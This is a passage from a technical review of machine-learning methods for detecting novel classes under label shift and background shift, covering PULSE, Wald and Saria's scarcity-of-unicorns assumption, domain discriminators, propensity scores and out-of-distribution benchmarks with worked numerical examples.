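PULSE had the highest accuracy on every dataset. DANCE was more accurate than BODA on CIFAR-10 (70.4%) and CIFAR-100 (47.3%), but it recognised only 1.2% of the novel images in CIFAR-100. PULSE recognised 63.5% of the novel images in CIFAR-100 and 88.4% in CIFAR-10.

The k-PU results show how errors accumulate. On CIFAR-100, Entity30, Newsgroups-20 and DermNet, k-PU's error in α equalled α to three decimal places, so it estimated a novel share of about zero. Its classifier had the opposite fault on CIFAR-100, where it recognised 99.1% of the novel images but classified only 22.6% of the known ones correctly. PULSE did not always estimate α best, since its error on CIFAR-100 was 0.078, compared with 0.046 for the plain domain discriminator.

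The comparison with open-set domain adaptation somewhat favours PULSE, since those methods target a broader problem and ran with their default settings. Several of them flag an input when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that this threshold is hard to choose, because lowering it catches more novel inputs but also wrongly flags more known ones. Garg and colleagues got better results from these methods by varying the threshold or removing the training terms that align source and target. PULSE avoids a hand-picked threshold by using its estimate of α to decide how many examples to treat as novel.

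These novel classes also made up 22% to 64% of the target, and a class that has just appeared may be much rarer. On six of the seven datasets, PULSE's error in α was between 0.04 and 0.08, and an error of that size could hide a novel class with a share of 0.07.

### Later methods

Strong positivity fails for some very common distributions. A normal distribution gives every input some probability, so if all the classes are normal, no input belongs to one class alone. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* replaces the telltale inputs with an assumption about the shape of the classes. For every class k, including the novel one,

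P(x | k) = P(x | 0) · exp(aₖ + bₖ · φ(x))

Here class 0 is one of the known classes, φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and the learner estimates aₖ and bₖ. The distribution of class 0 can have any shape. A mixture of known and novel classes generally does not fit this formula, which rules out the ambiguity described above. This allows the novel class to overlap the known ones everywhere. The method alternates between estimating each target input's class probabilities and refitting a logistic regression. Unlike PULSE, it also gives confidence intervals for the class shares.

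The researchers simulated three known classes and a novel class with α = 0.4, all normally distributed. PULSE overestimated α by 5% to 6% on average, and the new method by less than 1%. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals for α contained the true value in 94% to 95% of the simulations. The test was favourable because the simulated classes fitted the formula exactly.

Another experiment used a dataset of 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the novel class. The novel class's true share was again 0.4. The new method estimated 0.414, with a confidence interval from 0.387 to 0.442, while PULSE was slightly closer at 0.388. But PULSE estimated the shares of the three known classes as 0.112, 0.133 and 0.368, when each made up 0.2 of the target. On held-out phones, the new method's accuracy was 94.5% and PULSE's was 78.9%. For photographs, φ(x) would have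 to come from a pretrained network, and the formula might not hold for that network's features.

In *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) correct an existing classifier for the target without retraining it. Their method needs the source classifier, a detector that scores how likely an input is to belong to a known class, unlabelled target data, and a reference set of unfamiliar inputs. They make the reference set by adding random noise to source images, so they need no real examples of a novel class.

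The method has three stages. It runs the detector on the source and reference images to work out how common unfamiliar inputs would have to be in the source for the detector's probabilities to be right. It then searches for the class frequencies and α that make the target data most likely. Finally, it corrects α for the detector's errors with the formula

1 − α = (target average − reference average) / (source average − reference average)

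where each average is the detector's mean score on that set of images. Suppose the detector averages 0.9 on source images, 0.2 on reference images and 0.83 on target images. The known share is then 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9, and α is 0.1.

This correction is right only if the novel images have the same average score as the reference images, and noisy photographs may be a poor substitute for a real new class. If the novel images in this example averaged 0.5 instead of 0.2, the target average would be 0.86 and the method would estimate α as 0.06. The known images must also have the same average score in both datasets. Under label shift, this is guaranteed only if the detector gives every known class the same average score.

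Ye and colleagues tested the method with several detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, using novel images from other datasets. They measured the mean squared error in the ratios of target to source class frequencies. In one CIFAR-10 test, the most common known class was ten times as common as the rarest, and the novel images resembled the known ones. With equal numbers of novel and known images, the method had an error of 0.026 when its detector used the classifier's largest raw output, compared with 0.168 for the best of four label-shift methods that ignore novel classes. With one novel image per hundred known ones, the method's error was 0.007, compared with 0.002 for the best of those four. In the corresponding CIFAR-100 test, with equal numbers of novel and known images but novel images from very different datasets, the method's error was between 1.0 and 2.2, depending on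 the detector. Assuming that the class frequencies had not changed would have given an error of 0.43. The correction therefore may not improve on the original classifier.

Some researchers now use "label shift" for the whole field. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) treats open-set domain adaptation as a case of "extreme label shift". In these terms, a novel class is one whose frequency rises from zero. Despite the name, the distributions of the known classes may also change.

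The guarantees for PULSE, the density formula and Ye and colleagues' correction all assume that Pₛ(x | y) equals Pₜ(x | y) for every known class. In the three-region example, the learner finds from the source that 80% of class 1 falls in R1, but it cannot measure this percentage again in the unlabelled target. If the percentage falls to 40% in the target, dividing by 0.80 gives half of class 1's true share, and the learner counts the other half as novel. Garg and colleagues left experiments with changing class distributions to future work.

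## Why the label-shift conditions fail under background shift

In the three-region example, suppose class 1's mix of subtypes changes, so that 60% of the class falls in region R1 in the target, down from 80% in the source. The true shares are still 0.5 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and 0.1 for the novel class.

| Region | Class 1 in source | Class 1 in target | Whole target under label shift | Whole target after the change |
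|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| R3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The label-shift formula divides 0.30 by the source figure of 0.80 and gives an estimate of 0.375 for class 1. The estimate for class 2 is still 0.4, which leaves 0.225 as the estimate of α, more than twice the true value.

The proof by Garg and colleagues needs fixed class distributions at exactly this step. On the telltale inputs of class j, the ratio in the formula is

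Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x | j) = πⱼ · Pₜ(x | j) / Pₛ(x | j)

Under label shift, Pₜ(x | j) equals Pₛ(x | j), so only the share πⱼ can differ between source and target. Here the class distribution also differs, which adds a factor of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

The target data do not reveal the mistake, because shares of 0.375 and 0.4, with a novel class of 0.225 that lies entirely in R3, reproduce all three target fractions exactly. The rescaling step in PULSE does not help, since it also gives an α of 0.225.

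The opposite change can hide a novel class. If 96% of class 1 falls in R1 in the target, the three regions hold 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28 of the target. The formula then gives the known classes shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so it estimates a share of zero for the novel class, which still makes up a tenth of the data.

### Two problems with the same data

Wald and Saria prove that without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can guarantee better-than-chance detection, even when a perfect detector exists. Their proof compares two problems in which the known and novel groups are swapped.

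Suppose the source contains only bakeries, and the target is half supermarkets and half mountain lakes. In one problem the supermarkets are known and the lakes are novel, and in the other it is the reverse. A person would find the second problem absurd, but the unlabelled images are the same in both. A detector that is wrong on a fraction r of the target in one problem is wrong on 1 − r in the other, because every right answer becomes a wrong one. Its error therefore averages 0.5 over the two problems and is at least 0.5 on one of them.

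In this example the source contains neither supermarkets nor lakes, so support overlap fails. One might hope that overlap, together with telltale inputs for each known class, would be enough. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that it is not. Their example has four possible inputs and a small number ε, which sets how much of each known class lies outside its telltale input. With ε = 0.1 and kinds of photograph in place of their numbered inputs, the source looks like this:

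- "Shopping" makes up 8/9 of the source. Of its images, 90% show bakeries and 10% show banquet halls.
- "Workplace" makes up 1/9 of the source. Of its images, 90% show offices and 10% show conference rooms.

The target is half conference rooms and half banquet halls, and α is 0.5.

| Image | Share of source | Share of target | True class in problem A | True class in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
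| Bakery | 80.0% | 0% | – | – |
| Office | 10.0% | 0% | – | – |
| Conference room | 1.1% | 50% | Workplace | Novel |
| Banquet hall | 8.9% | 50% | Novel | Shopping |

Strong positivity holds in both problems. Bakeries are telltale inputs for "shopping", because neither "workplace" nor the novel class produces them, and offices are telltale inputs for "workplace". In matrix form, the probabilities of these two kinds of image are

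| | Shopping | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.9 | 0 |
| Office | 0 | 0.9 |

This matrix is diagonal and has full rank, as the condition requires. Support overlap also holds, because the source contains both conference rooms and banquet halls. Each problem has a perfect classifier, which gives every conference room one label and every banquet hall another. But the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in A and B, so the role-swap argument applies again, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 on both problems.

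The label-shift formula gives a third answer, that everything is novel. It estimates a share of zero for both known classes because bakeries and offices have disappeared from the target.

The impossibility also holds for a smaller novel class. Suppose bakeries and offices make up 86% of the target, conference rooms and banquet halls make up 7% each, and exactly one of the last two groups is novel. Even a learner given α = 0.07 cannot determine which group is novel. Its error, averaged over the two possibilities, is at least 7%, the same error it would have if it never flagged anything.

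### What separability adds

Neither problem satisfies separability, which requires that novel inputs never occur in the source. The novel images in problem A look exactly like the banquet halls that make up 8.9% of the source, and those in problem B look exactly like the conference rooms that make up 1.1%.

Wald and Saria state this requirement explicitly, alongside support overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues instead assume separability, which requires support overlap and a model that detects novelty without error. Because they measure errors on the target, this assumption, read literally, allows the four-image example they use to prove impossibility. But their other arguments show that they intend the stronger condition. For example, they argue that with unlimited data a domain discriminator would assign novel inputs to the target with probability 1, which is true only if the source never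 produces such inputs.

With both requirements in place, the target data determine α. Let B be the set of inputs that the source can produce. All known target inputs lie in B, by overlap, and no novel input does. Therefore

Pₜ(B) = (1 − α) · 1 + α · 0 = 1 − α

The novel-class share is the fraction of the target that the source could not have produced. Calculating it does not involve the distribution of inputs within any known class, so changes in those distributions cannot distort it.

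In the three-region example, suppose the learner finds a feature that divides R3 into a part with only known inputs and a part with only novel ones. After the change in class 1, the known part holds 0.36 of the target and the novel part 0.10. The source has no inputs in the novel part, so α is 0.10. If more of class 1 moves from R1 to R3, the known part grows but the novel part stays at 0.10.

The learner has to use the new feature correctly. The minimum-ratio formula still gives 0.375 for class 1 and 0.225 for α, because it still relies on the source figure for R1. Another formula, from Garg and colleagues for separable problems, estimates the shares of the known classes by a least-squares fit over all the inputs that the source can produce. It gives about 0.40 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2 and 0.11 for α. This value of α is close to the truth, but the fit wrongly makes class 2 larger than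 class 1.

Separability alone does not determine the shares of the known classes. Even if every image in R1 belongs to class 1 and every image in R2 to class 2, the known part of R3 could belong to either class, so class 1 could make up anywhere from 0.30 to 0.66 of the target. Separating novel inputs from known ones is therefore easier than classifying the known inputs after a background shift.

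Wald and Saria prove the result for α with a more general rule: choose the smallest novel share for which the source could have produced all the remaining inputs. With a smaller share than the true one, some novel inputs would have to be explained as known, which is impossible under separability. In the four-image example, the rule gives α = 0 because the source can produce everything in the target. The rule is correct only if separability holds, and the data don't show whether it does.

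When the known classes do not change at all, the weaker condition of irreducibility is enough. It requires only that the novel class is not itself a mixture containing the source distribution, so novel inputs may resemble known ones. Under background shift, an excess of familiar-looking images could instead come from a known subtype that has become more common, and irreducibility does not rule this out.

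### Rare events that stay rare

Exact separability is a strict condition, and a finite sample cannot confirm it. A subtype that makes up one in 10,000 source images has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent and makes up 7% of the target, it looks just like a novel class, even though support overlap holds.

Wald and Saria propose a condition that they call the scarcity of unicorns, where a "unicorn" is an event that is rare in the source. They assume that such events stay rare among the known target inputs. To make this precise, they consider every detector in the available class of models that flags at most a fraction β of the source. The divergence between the source and the known target data is

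d = the largest value of 2 · |Pₛ(flagged) − Pₜ(flagged | known)| over these detectors

The assumption is that, for a chosen β, d does not exceed some limit below 1.

Suppose banquet halls make up 1% of the source images and 10% of the known target images, and β is 0.01. A detector that flags exactly the banquet halls meets the limit on source alarms, so the divergence d is at least 2 × |0.01 − 0.10| = 0.18. The extra false alarms are at most d/2, so if d is 0.18, a detector that flags 1% of the source images can flag at most 1% + 9% = 10% of the known target images.

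Changes among common subtypes matter much less. Suppose instead that banquet halls grow from 10% to 40% and bakeries shrink from 40% to 10%. With β at 0.01, a detector can flag at most a tenth of the banquet halls, which would be 1% of the source and 4% of the known target. The divergence is then 0.06, compared with 0.6 without the limit on source alarms. The unrestricted measure is called the H-divergence and is standard in domain adaptation theory.

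The divergence also depends on the available detectors. If none of them can distinguish banquet halls from other shops, growth in banquet halls alone does not increase the divergence. A more flexible class of detectors can distinguish more of the rare groups, so the same assumption becomes stronger.

Wald and Saria show that support overlap is the special case in which β and the divergence are both zero. Under overlap, any event with probability zero in the source also has probability zero among the known target inputs. But a β of zero is useful only if the novel class is absent from the source. In the four-image example, a detector with β = 0 could flag neither conference rooms nor banquet halls and would miss the whole novel class.

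A larger β can let the scarcity assumption select one of the two problems in that example. Let β be 0.02 and suppose that detectors flag or accept each kind of image as a whole. In problem A, conference rooms make up 1.1% of the source but all the known target images, and the divergence is about 1.98. In problem B, the known target images are all banquet halls, which are too common in the source to count as rare, and the divergence is about 0.02. The scarcity assumption therefore rules out A and leaves B. A learner that relies on it will flag the conference rooms, and if A is the true problem, every answer will be wrong.

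The user has to choose β from knowledge of the problem. Wald and Saria suggest setting it near the source false positive rate of an ideal detector. That rate could be zero for images with a distinctive new pattern. For patients described by vital signs and laboratory results, a new disease may resemble some past cases, and clinicians or regulators would have to decide how much resemblance to allow. If β is too small, the detector cannot flag the novel class. A larger β allows more false alarms on source data and usually a larger divergence, which loosens the bound on the detector's error.

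The target data can't be used to calculate the divergence, because nobody knows which of its inputs are novel. Wald and Saria suggest using a second hospital, where no new patient group is thought to have appeared, as a stand-in. A classifier is trained to flag as many of the second hospital's records as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of the first hospital's. If the best classifier flags 1% of the first hospital's records and 6% of the second's, the estimated divergence is 0.10. This gives a usable limit only if the ordinary patients in the target differ from the source no more than the second hospital's patients do, and a pandemic could easily change them more.

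### Other ways to identify the novel class

The label-shift conditions apply again when subtype labels in the source turn a background shift into a label shift. This is plausible when the subtypes form a short, stable list, such as established cell types, but much less so for hospital patients. Clustering could replace missing subtype labels, but Wald and Saria think clusters in high-dimensional data are unlikely to generally match the groups whose sizes shift.

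**Propensity scores.** In PU learning, the propensity score is the probability that a positive example with features x has a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, introduced it to handle biased labelling. For instance, a patient's record contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and on social circumstances. In novelty detection, the labelled positives are the source examples and the unlabelled positives are the known target examples. With equal numbers of each, the score is

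e(x) = Pₛ(x) / (Pₛ(x) + Pₜ(x | known))

When banquet halls grow from 10% of source images to 40% of known target images, their score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. With 1,000 source images and 1,000 known target images, the combined data contain 500 banquet halls, so each of the 100 in the source represents 1 / 0.2 = 5. The training method of Bekker and colleagues first treats all target images as novel, then counts each source banquet hall as five known examples and minus four novel ones. These negative weights cancel the 400 banquet halls in the target, so the method does not count their growth as novelty.

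The correction works if the scores are right, but estimating them brings back the original problem. The 400 target banquet halls could all be known, with a score of 0.2, or 100 could be known and 300 could be novel lookalikes, with a score of 0.5. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, show that infinitely many combinations of propensity scores and class probabilities fit the same data, including the one that treats every unlabelled example as negative.

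Bekker and colleagues make the scores identifiable by assuming that they depend on only some of the recorded attributes. The learner can then divide the data by those attributes and solve an ordinary PU problem in each group, if a condition such as irreducibility holds there. For example, a hospital that postponed planned surgery might divide patients into urgent and planned admissions. The assumption would be reasonable if the pandemic changed only the balance between the two, but it would fail if the urgent patients also became sicker on average. With many attributes the groups become too small, since ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 of them. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that the approach also breaks down when labelling depends on variables that nobody recorded.

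Gerych and colleagues prove that if the positive and negative classes never overlap, the score is identifiable even when it can take any positive value at each input. In novelty detection, this non-overlap condition is separability: any target input that the source can produce must be known. Requiring a positive score for every known input amounts to support overlap. They also prove that weaker conditions, including irreducibility, are not enough to identify an unrestricted score. They consider non-overlap plausible for photographs, where the pixels normally determine which objects are present, but not for COVID-19 patients described only by temperature and a symptom questionnaire. Even when the classes do not overlap, their method has to estimate a ratio of two densities, which is difficult with high-dimensional data.

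When the classes overlap, restrictions on the propensity score can replace separability. Gerych and colleagues assume that the propensity score has a simple mathematical form and that positive examples resembling negatives are less likely to have labels. They also require some inputs that are certainly positive. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) instead give the class probability and the propensity score the same parametric form, such as a logistic curve. These restrictions may suit a doctor who diagnoses the clearest cases first, but there is no obvious reason for a change in which patients come to a hospital to follow such a curve.

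*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) replaces estimation of the scores with an assumption about labelling that it shows is more general than several common ones. This assumption still concerns how positive examples come to be labelled, so an operator would have to decide whether it also describes a change in the known classes over time.

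Some PU methods assume invariance of order, meaning that the inputs most likely to have labels are also the most likely to be positive. Wald and Saria summarise the assumption for novelty detection roughly as follows: if an input is more common in the source than in the target, it is more common in the known target data than in the novel class. The assumption is plausible when annotators label the most typical examples first.

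The label-shift conditions can fail when a known group shrinks just as a similar novel one appears. Suppose 10% of a hospital's past patients had a cough, and this falls to 2% of its ordinary patients during a lockdown. A new disease then accounts for 5% of all patients, and 80% of those who have it cough. Coughing patients make up 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9% of the target, down from 10% in the past, but about two-thirds of them have the new disease. A detector that follows the assumed order would rank them among the least suspicious.

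Wald and Saria also object that the assumption treats the source and the known target data asymmetrically. A new patient group should be detectable in either of two hospitals, whichever one supplied the source data. Their own scarcity assumption only partly meets this standard. If a patient group is rare in hospital A and common in hospital B, the scarcity assumption can fail when A is the source but hold when B is.

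## How changes in known classes mislead novelty detectors

Under separability, some available model can tell novel inputs from known ones, but training may not find it. Two common kinds of detector can mistake known inputs for novel ones. A detector trained only on source data flags inputs it is unsure about, which can include a rare known subtype. A domain discriminator flags inputs that have become more common, so it can also flag a known subtype whose share of the data has grown.

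### Rare subtypes and source-only detectors

Training a classifier minimises its average error over the source data, so a subtype that supplies a tenth of the images has little influence on the result. Wald and Saria note that very large models tend to perform poorly on small subgroups. If the classifier is unsure about such a subtype, the detector raises few false alarms as long as the subtype stays rare.

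Suppose the known images consist of two subtypes, A and B, and the threshold flags 2% of A and 30% of B. With 90% A and 10% B, the false positive rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the mix reverses, the rate rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 target images, of which 70 are novel, when recall is 80%.

| | 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from A | 17 | 2 |
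| False alarms from B | 28 | 251 |
| Correct alarms | 56 | 56 |
| All alarms | 101 | 309 |
| Precision | 56% | 18% |

The detector scores each image as before. Its source false positive rate, β, is still 4.8%, so a check on held-out source images would not reveal the problem. After the reversal, the detector would raise 272 alarms per 1,000 images even with no novel class, compared with 101 under the original mix, when 70 of the images were novel.

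If A and B were labelled classes, the operator could correct for the change by using label-shift methods to estimate that B now makes up 90% of the known images. The operator could then weight each source image of B by 9 and each source image of A by 1/9, calculate the expected false positive rate of 27.2%, and choose a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold would probably reduce recall somewhat, but the operator would at least know the trade-off.

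If A and B are unlabelled subtypes of a single class, the operator cannot make this correction and sees only the jump from 101 alarms to 309. Someone who assumes that the false positive rate is still 4.8% and recall is still 80% will solve

0.309 = 0.8α + 0.048(1 − α)

and estimate α at about 0.35, five times its true value.

### Growing subtypes and domain discriminators

A domain discriminator can learn any difference between source and target, whether or not it comes from the novel class. With equal numbers of source and target examples, its ideal score is the probability that an input came from the target:

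s(x) = Pₜ(x) / (Pₛ(x) + Pₜ(x))

Suppose there are 1,000 images from each dataset, and that images within each subtype look the same in both.

| Group | Source images | Target images after the reversal | Ideal score if the mix stays the same | Ideal score after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 93 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| B | 100 | 837 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Novel | 0 | 70 | 1 | 1 |

If the mix of known classes stays the same, every known image scores 0.48, and a threshold of 0.5 flags all the novel images and no others. After the reversal, the same threshold flags 837 known images and 70 novel ones, so fewer than 8% of the flagged images are novel. The discriminator still does what it was trained to do, because an image of B is more likely to come from the target than from the source.

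The ranking is still perfect, because the novel images have the highest score. Any cut between 0.89 and 1 would work, but the lower limit depends on how much B has grown, which the operator does not know. If B had made up 1% of the source instead of 10%, its score would be 0.99. Some methods use an estimate of α to choose the cut, but Wald and Saria point out that most ways of estimating α assume that the known classes have not changed.

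Chaudhari and colleagues note that methods based on domain discriminators still have guarantees under background shift when data are unlimited. With a finite sample, the model has to estimate the scores, and a small error can reverse the ranking of two examples whose true scores are 0.99 and 1.

A model that is too simple to fit the ideal score can also rank points in the wrong order. Wald and Saria illustrate this with points in a plane. The known data form two clusters, whose proportions differ between source and target, and the novel class forms a third. A straight line could separate the novel cluster from the other two. But their domain discriminator, a logistic regression whose boundary is also a straight line, mainly separates the two known clusters from each other. One known cluster ends up on the "novel" side, and the novel points are not the ones farthest from the boundary.

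The image counts above show why training favours this outcome. Suppose a simple model can flag either B or the novel class, but not both. If it flags B, it makes 263 errors in classifying the 2,000 images as source or target: it flags 100 source images and misses 163 target images. If it flags only the novel class, it makes 930 errors, because it misses every known image in the target. Training therefore favours flagging B, which produces 837 false alarms and finds no novel images. If the novel images score between A and B, they score higher than only the known target images in A, which are a tenth of all known target images, so the AUROC is 0.10.

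The preference reverses if the model is not allowed to flag any source images. It then cannot flag B, but it can still flag the novel class, which is 7% of the target. The ROC curves in Wald and Saria's example follow the same pattern. The discriminator separates source from target better at most source false positive rates, but the best novelty detector flags more target points when that rate is very low.

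Wald and Saria acknowledge that a more flexible discriminator could fit all three clusters. However, the novel class may be a small subgroup of the target, and large models tend to do badly on small subgroups. Chaudhari and colleagues found that domain discriminators underperformed in practice even when separability held, and analysed the problem mathematically for linear models with Gaussian data.

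Source-only detectors and domain discriminators can fail on different images. If the classifier is confident about a subtype, a source-only detector will not flag it however common it becomes, but a domain discriminator may. If the classifier is uncertain about a subtype that stays as rare as it was in the source data, the source-only detector will still flag some of its images, while the discriminator has no basis for flagging them.

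### Tests on images from new conditions

Most experiments from outside this line of work test source-only detectors on known classes under new conditions, such as blur or a different artistic style. These changes are background shifts, usually without support overlap. The results therefore show how detectors respond to unfamiliar-looking members of known classes, but not how they respond to a change in subtype proportions alone.

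Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on normal images and tested them under original and changed conditions. In one experiment, one handwritten digit was normal and the other nine were anomalies. The training images came from MNIST, which has plain greyscale digits, and the shifted test images came from MNIST-M, where coloured patches cover the digits. The AUROC of RD4AD, a leading method at the time, fell from 0.989 on MNIST to 0.581 on MNIST-M. Deep SVDD, an older method, fell from 0.977 to 0.499, which is no better than chance.

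RD4AD trains one network to reconstruct the features that another network extracts from normal images. It gives an image a high novelty score if the reconstruction is poor. An unfamiliar digit leads to a poor reconstruction, but a familiar digit with an unfamiliar texture can too.

Milder changes lowered RD4AD's AUROC less. On MVTec, a set of photographs of products and materials with and without defects, its AUROC was 0.986 under the original conditions, 0.965 after a change in brightness and 0.901 with added noise. Cao and colleagues also developed a more robust method, GNL, which trains the network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image and adjusts the features of test images towards those of the training data. GNL raised the AUROC on MNIST-M to 0.709, but its AUROC of 0.969 on the original digits was slightly lower than RD4AD's.

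These AUROC figures may understate the number of false alarms. In the shifted tests, the normal and anomalous images undergo the same change. If that change raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC is unaffected, but a threshold chosen on source data may flag almost every image.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared the effects of novelty and shift more directly. They started from ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and selected 31,807 images from 637 other classes in the larger collection it came from. The novel images therefore differ from the known ones mainly in content. They then measured how well detectors separated these images from known classes under ordinary and changed conditions. The table gives the AUROC for four of the nine detectors they tested, averaged over 13 networks.

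| Detector | Ordinary known images | Corrupted known images | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy (raw class outputs) | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM (internal features) | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Nearest neighbours (internal features) | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks a known object in an unfamiliar style as more novel than an ordinary photograph of an unknown object. All nine detectors scored below 0.5 on artistic renditions and sketches. The simplest detector, which uses the highest class probability, had the best AUROC on all three shifted sets. On ordinary images, the best of the others beat it by only 0.009.

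A change to an image can affect its novelty score even when the classifier still labels it correctly. When researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier remained 98% confident of the correct label. ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

When run on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class, the detectors tended to score blurred images as novel and noisy images as known. They detected images of new classes at around chance level. Part of the detectors' response to shift must therefore come from simple properties of the images, not from what the network has learned about the classes.

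Whether flagging a shifted image is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose. Some researchers want to flag every image that the classifier would get wrong, including images of known classes. Wang and colleagues count flagging shifted images of known classes as a success. One of their detectors, which used the classifier's largest raw output, separated artistic renditions from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.87, and corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.68. For new classes, its AUROC was 0.80 on an easier set and 0.75 on a harder one. In open-set domain adaptation, the higher AUROC for renditions would be a warning sign, because the detector responds more strongly to a change of style than to a new class.

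*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced benchmarks that treat shifted images of known classes as known, which is closer to open-set domain adaptation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to ImageNet. It added corrupted images, artistic renditions and a resampled test set to the ordinary known images, and left the novel images unchanged. For the harder novel classes, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10. For the detector that uses the highest class probability as its score, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

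When the known images come from several groups, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the known images. The 0.608 is therefore an average of 0.760 on the ordinary images and some value below 0.608 on the shifted ones. A larger share of shifted images would have lowered it. A benchmark's AUROC thus applies only to that benchmark's mix of known images.

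The smallest drop was for MOS, a method that organises the classes into a two-level hierarchy. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.662.

More recently, Qu and colleagues tested detectors on Kurcuma, a collection of kitchen-utensil images from seven sources, including real photographs, clip art and synthetic images. Six standard detectors had average AUROCs between 0.494 and 0.498. GNL reached 0.611, and the researchers' own method, which tries to separate the features of the object from those of its surroundings, reached 0.700. These scores cover only shifted images, so they cannot separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the task. *Renormaly* (2026) also reports that conventional anomaly detectors often degrade substantially when conditions change. It argues that earlier remedies retrain the features but never explicitly correct the mismatch between a test image and the normal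 images used as a reference.

### Is a good classifier enough?

A closed-set classifier chooses only among the known classes. In their 2022 paper, *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need*, Vaze, Han and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones, and that the largest raw output is a strong novelty score. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark that Vaze and colleagues introduced isolates new classes from other kinds of shift. The claim in the paper's title therefore does not directly address changes in the known classes.

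Even without such changes, the evidence is mixed on whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting novelty. Wang and colleagues found that they were better on small datasets but worse on large ones, although the study compared only a few training methods. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, with two transformer networks that had over 81%. The transformers were not noticeably better at detecting novel classes. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most detection scores were designed for convolutional networks.

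Under background shift, accuracy on source data may also be a poor guide to accuracy on target data. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of subtype A and 75% of subtype B. If the source data is 90% A and 10% B, its accuracy is 96.6%, and the weakness on B is easy to overlook. If the target data reverses that mix, its accuracy falls to 77.4%.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a classifier that stays accurate on the shifted data also tends to detect novel classes better. Adding the shifted images reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4%. Zhang and colleagues then compared standard training with six forms of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images. Standard training had both the lowest accuracy on the mixed set and the lowest AUROC when the score was the highest class probability. DeepAugment, one of the augmentation methods,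 had the highest of both, with 57.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.635. This AUROC is still well below the 0.760 that standard training achieved before the shifted images were added.

Pretraining may help more. Zhang and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on many unlabelled images, improved classification, as well as detection with and without shifted images. Without labels for the target data, the operator still cannot confirm that a classifier remains accurate after the shift.

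Improving the classifier does not solve the problem with domain discriminators either. In the example with two subtypes, the ideal discriminator gives B a score of 0.89 even if the classifier labels every image of B correctly, because the score depends only on how common B is in each dataset.

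## Constrained learning as a method for background shift

A domain discriminator treats mistakes on source and target images alike, so it can reduce its total errors by flagging a known subtype that has grown. Wald and Saria propose a different rule: flag as much of the target as possible, but at most a fraction β of the source. Here β is a limit that the user sets, and β(h) is the source false positive rate of a particular detector h. If α(h) is the fraction of the target that h flags, the rule is

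maximise α(h) subject to β(h) ≤ β

Both quantities can be measured without novelty labels, because α(h) counts every flagged target image, known or novel.

The limit makes it costly to flag anything common in the source. The earlier example with subtypes A and B, in which B grew from 10% to 90% of the known images, shows the effect:

| Group | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9.3% |
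| B | 10% | 83.7% |
| Novel | 0% | 7% |

Suppose β is 1% and a simple model can flag only whole groups. Flagging B would use ten times the permitted share of the source, so the model has to flag the novel class. A domain discriminator that can also flag only whole groups would flag B.

A more flexible model could flag the novel class and also a tenth of B. Out of 1,000 target images, it would flag 70 novel images and about 84 known ones. If β were 0.1%, it would flag only about 8 known images. The choice of β therefore affects false alarms even when a perfect detector exists.

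With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best detector under this rule flags the inputs with the highest ratio Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about tests with a limited false positive rate. An ideal domain discriminator ranks inputs in the same order, so the rule can improve the ranking only when the model or the data are limited. The rule also sets a threshold without an estimate of α. In a toy example where the known classes did not shift, Wald and Saria found that the two methods learned almost the same direction and differed mainly in their thresholds.

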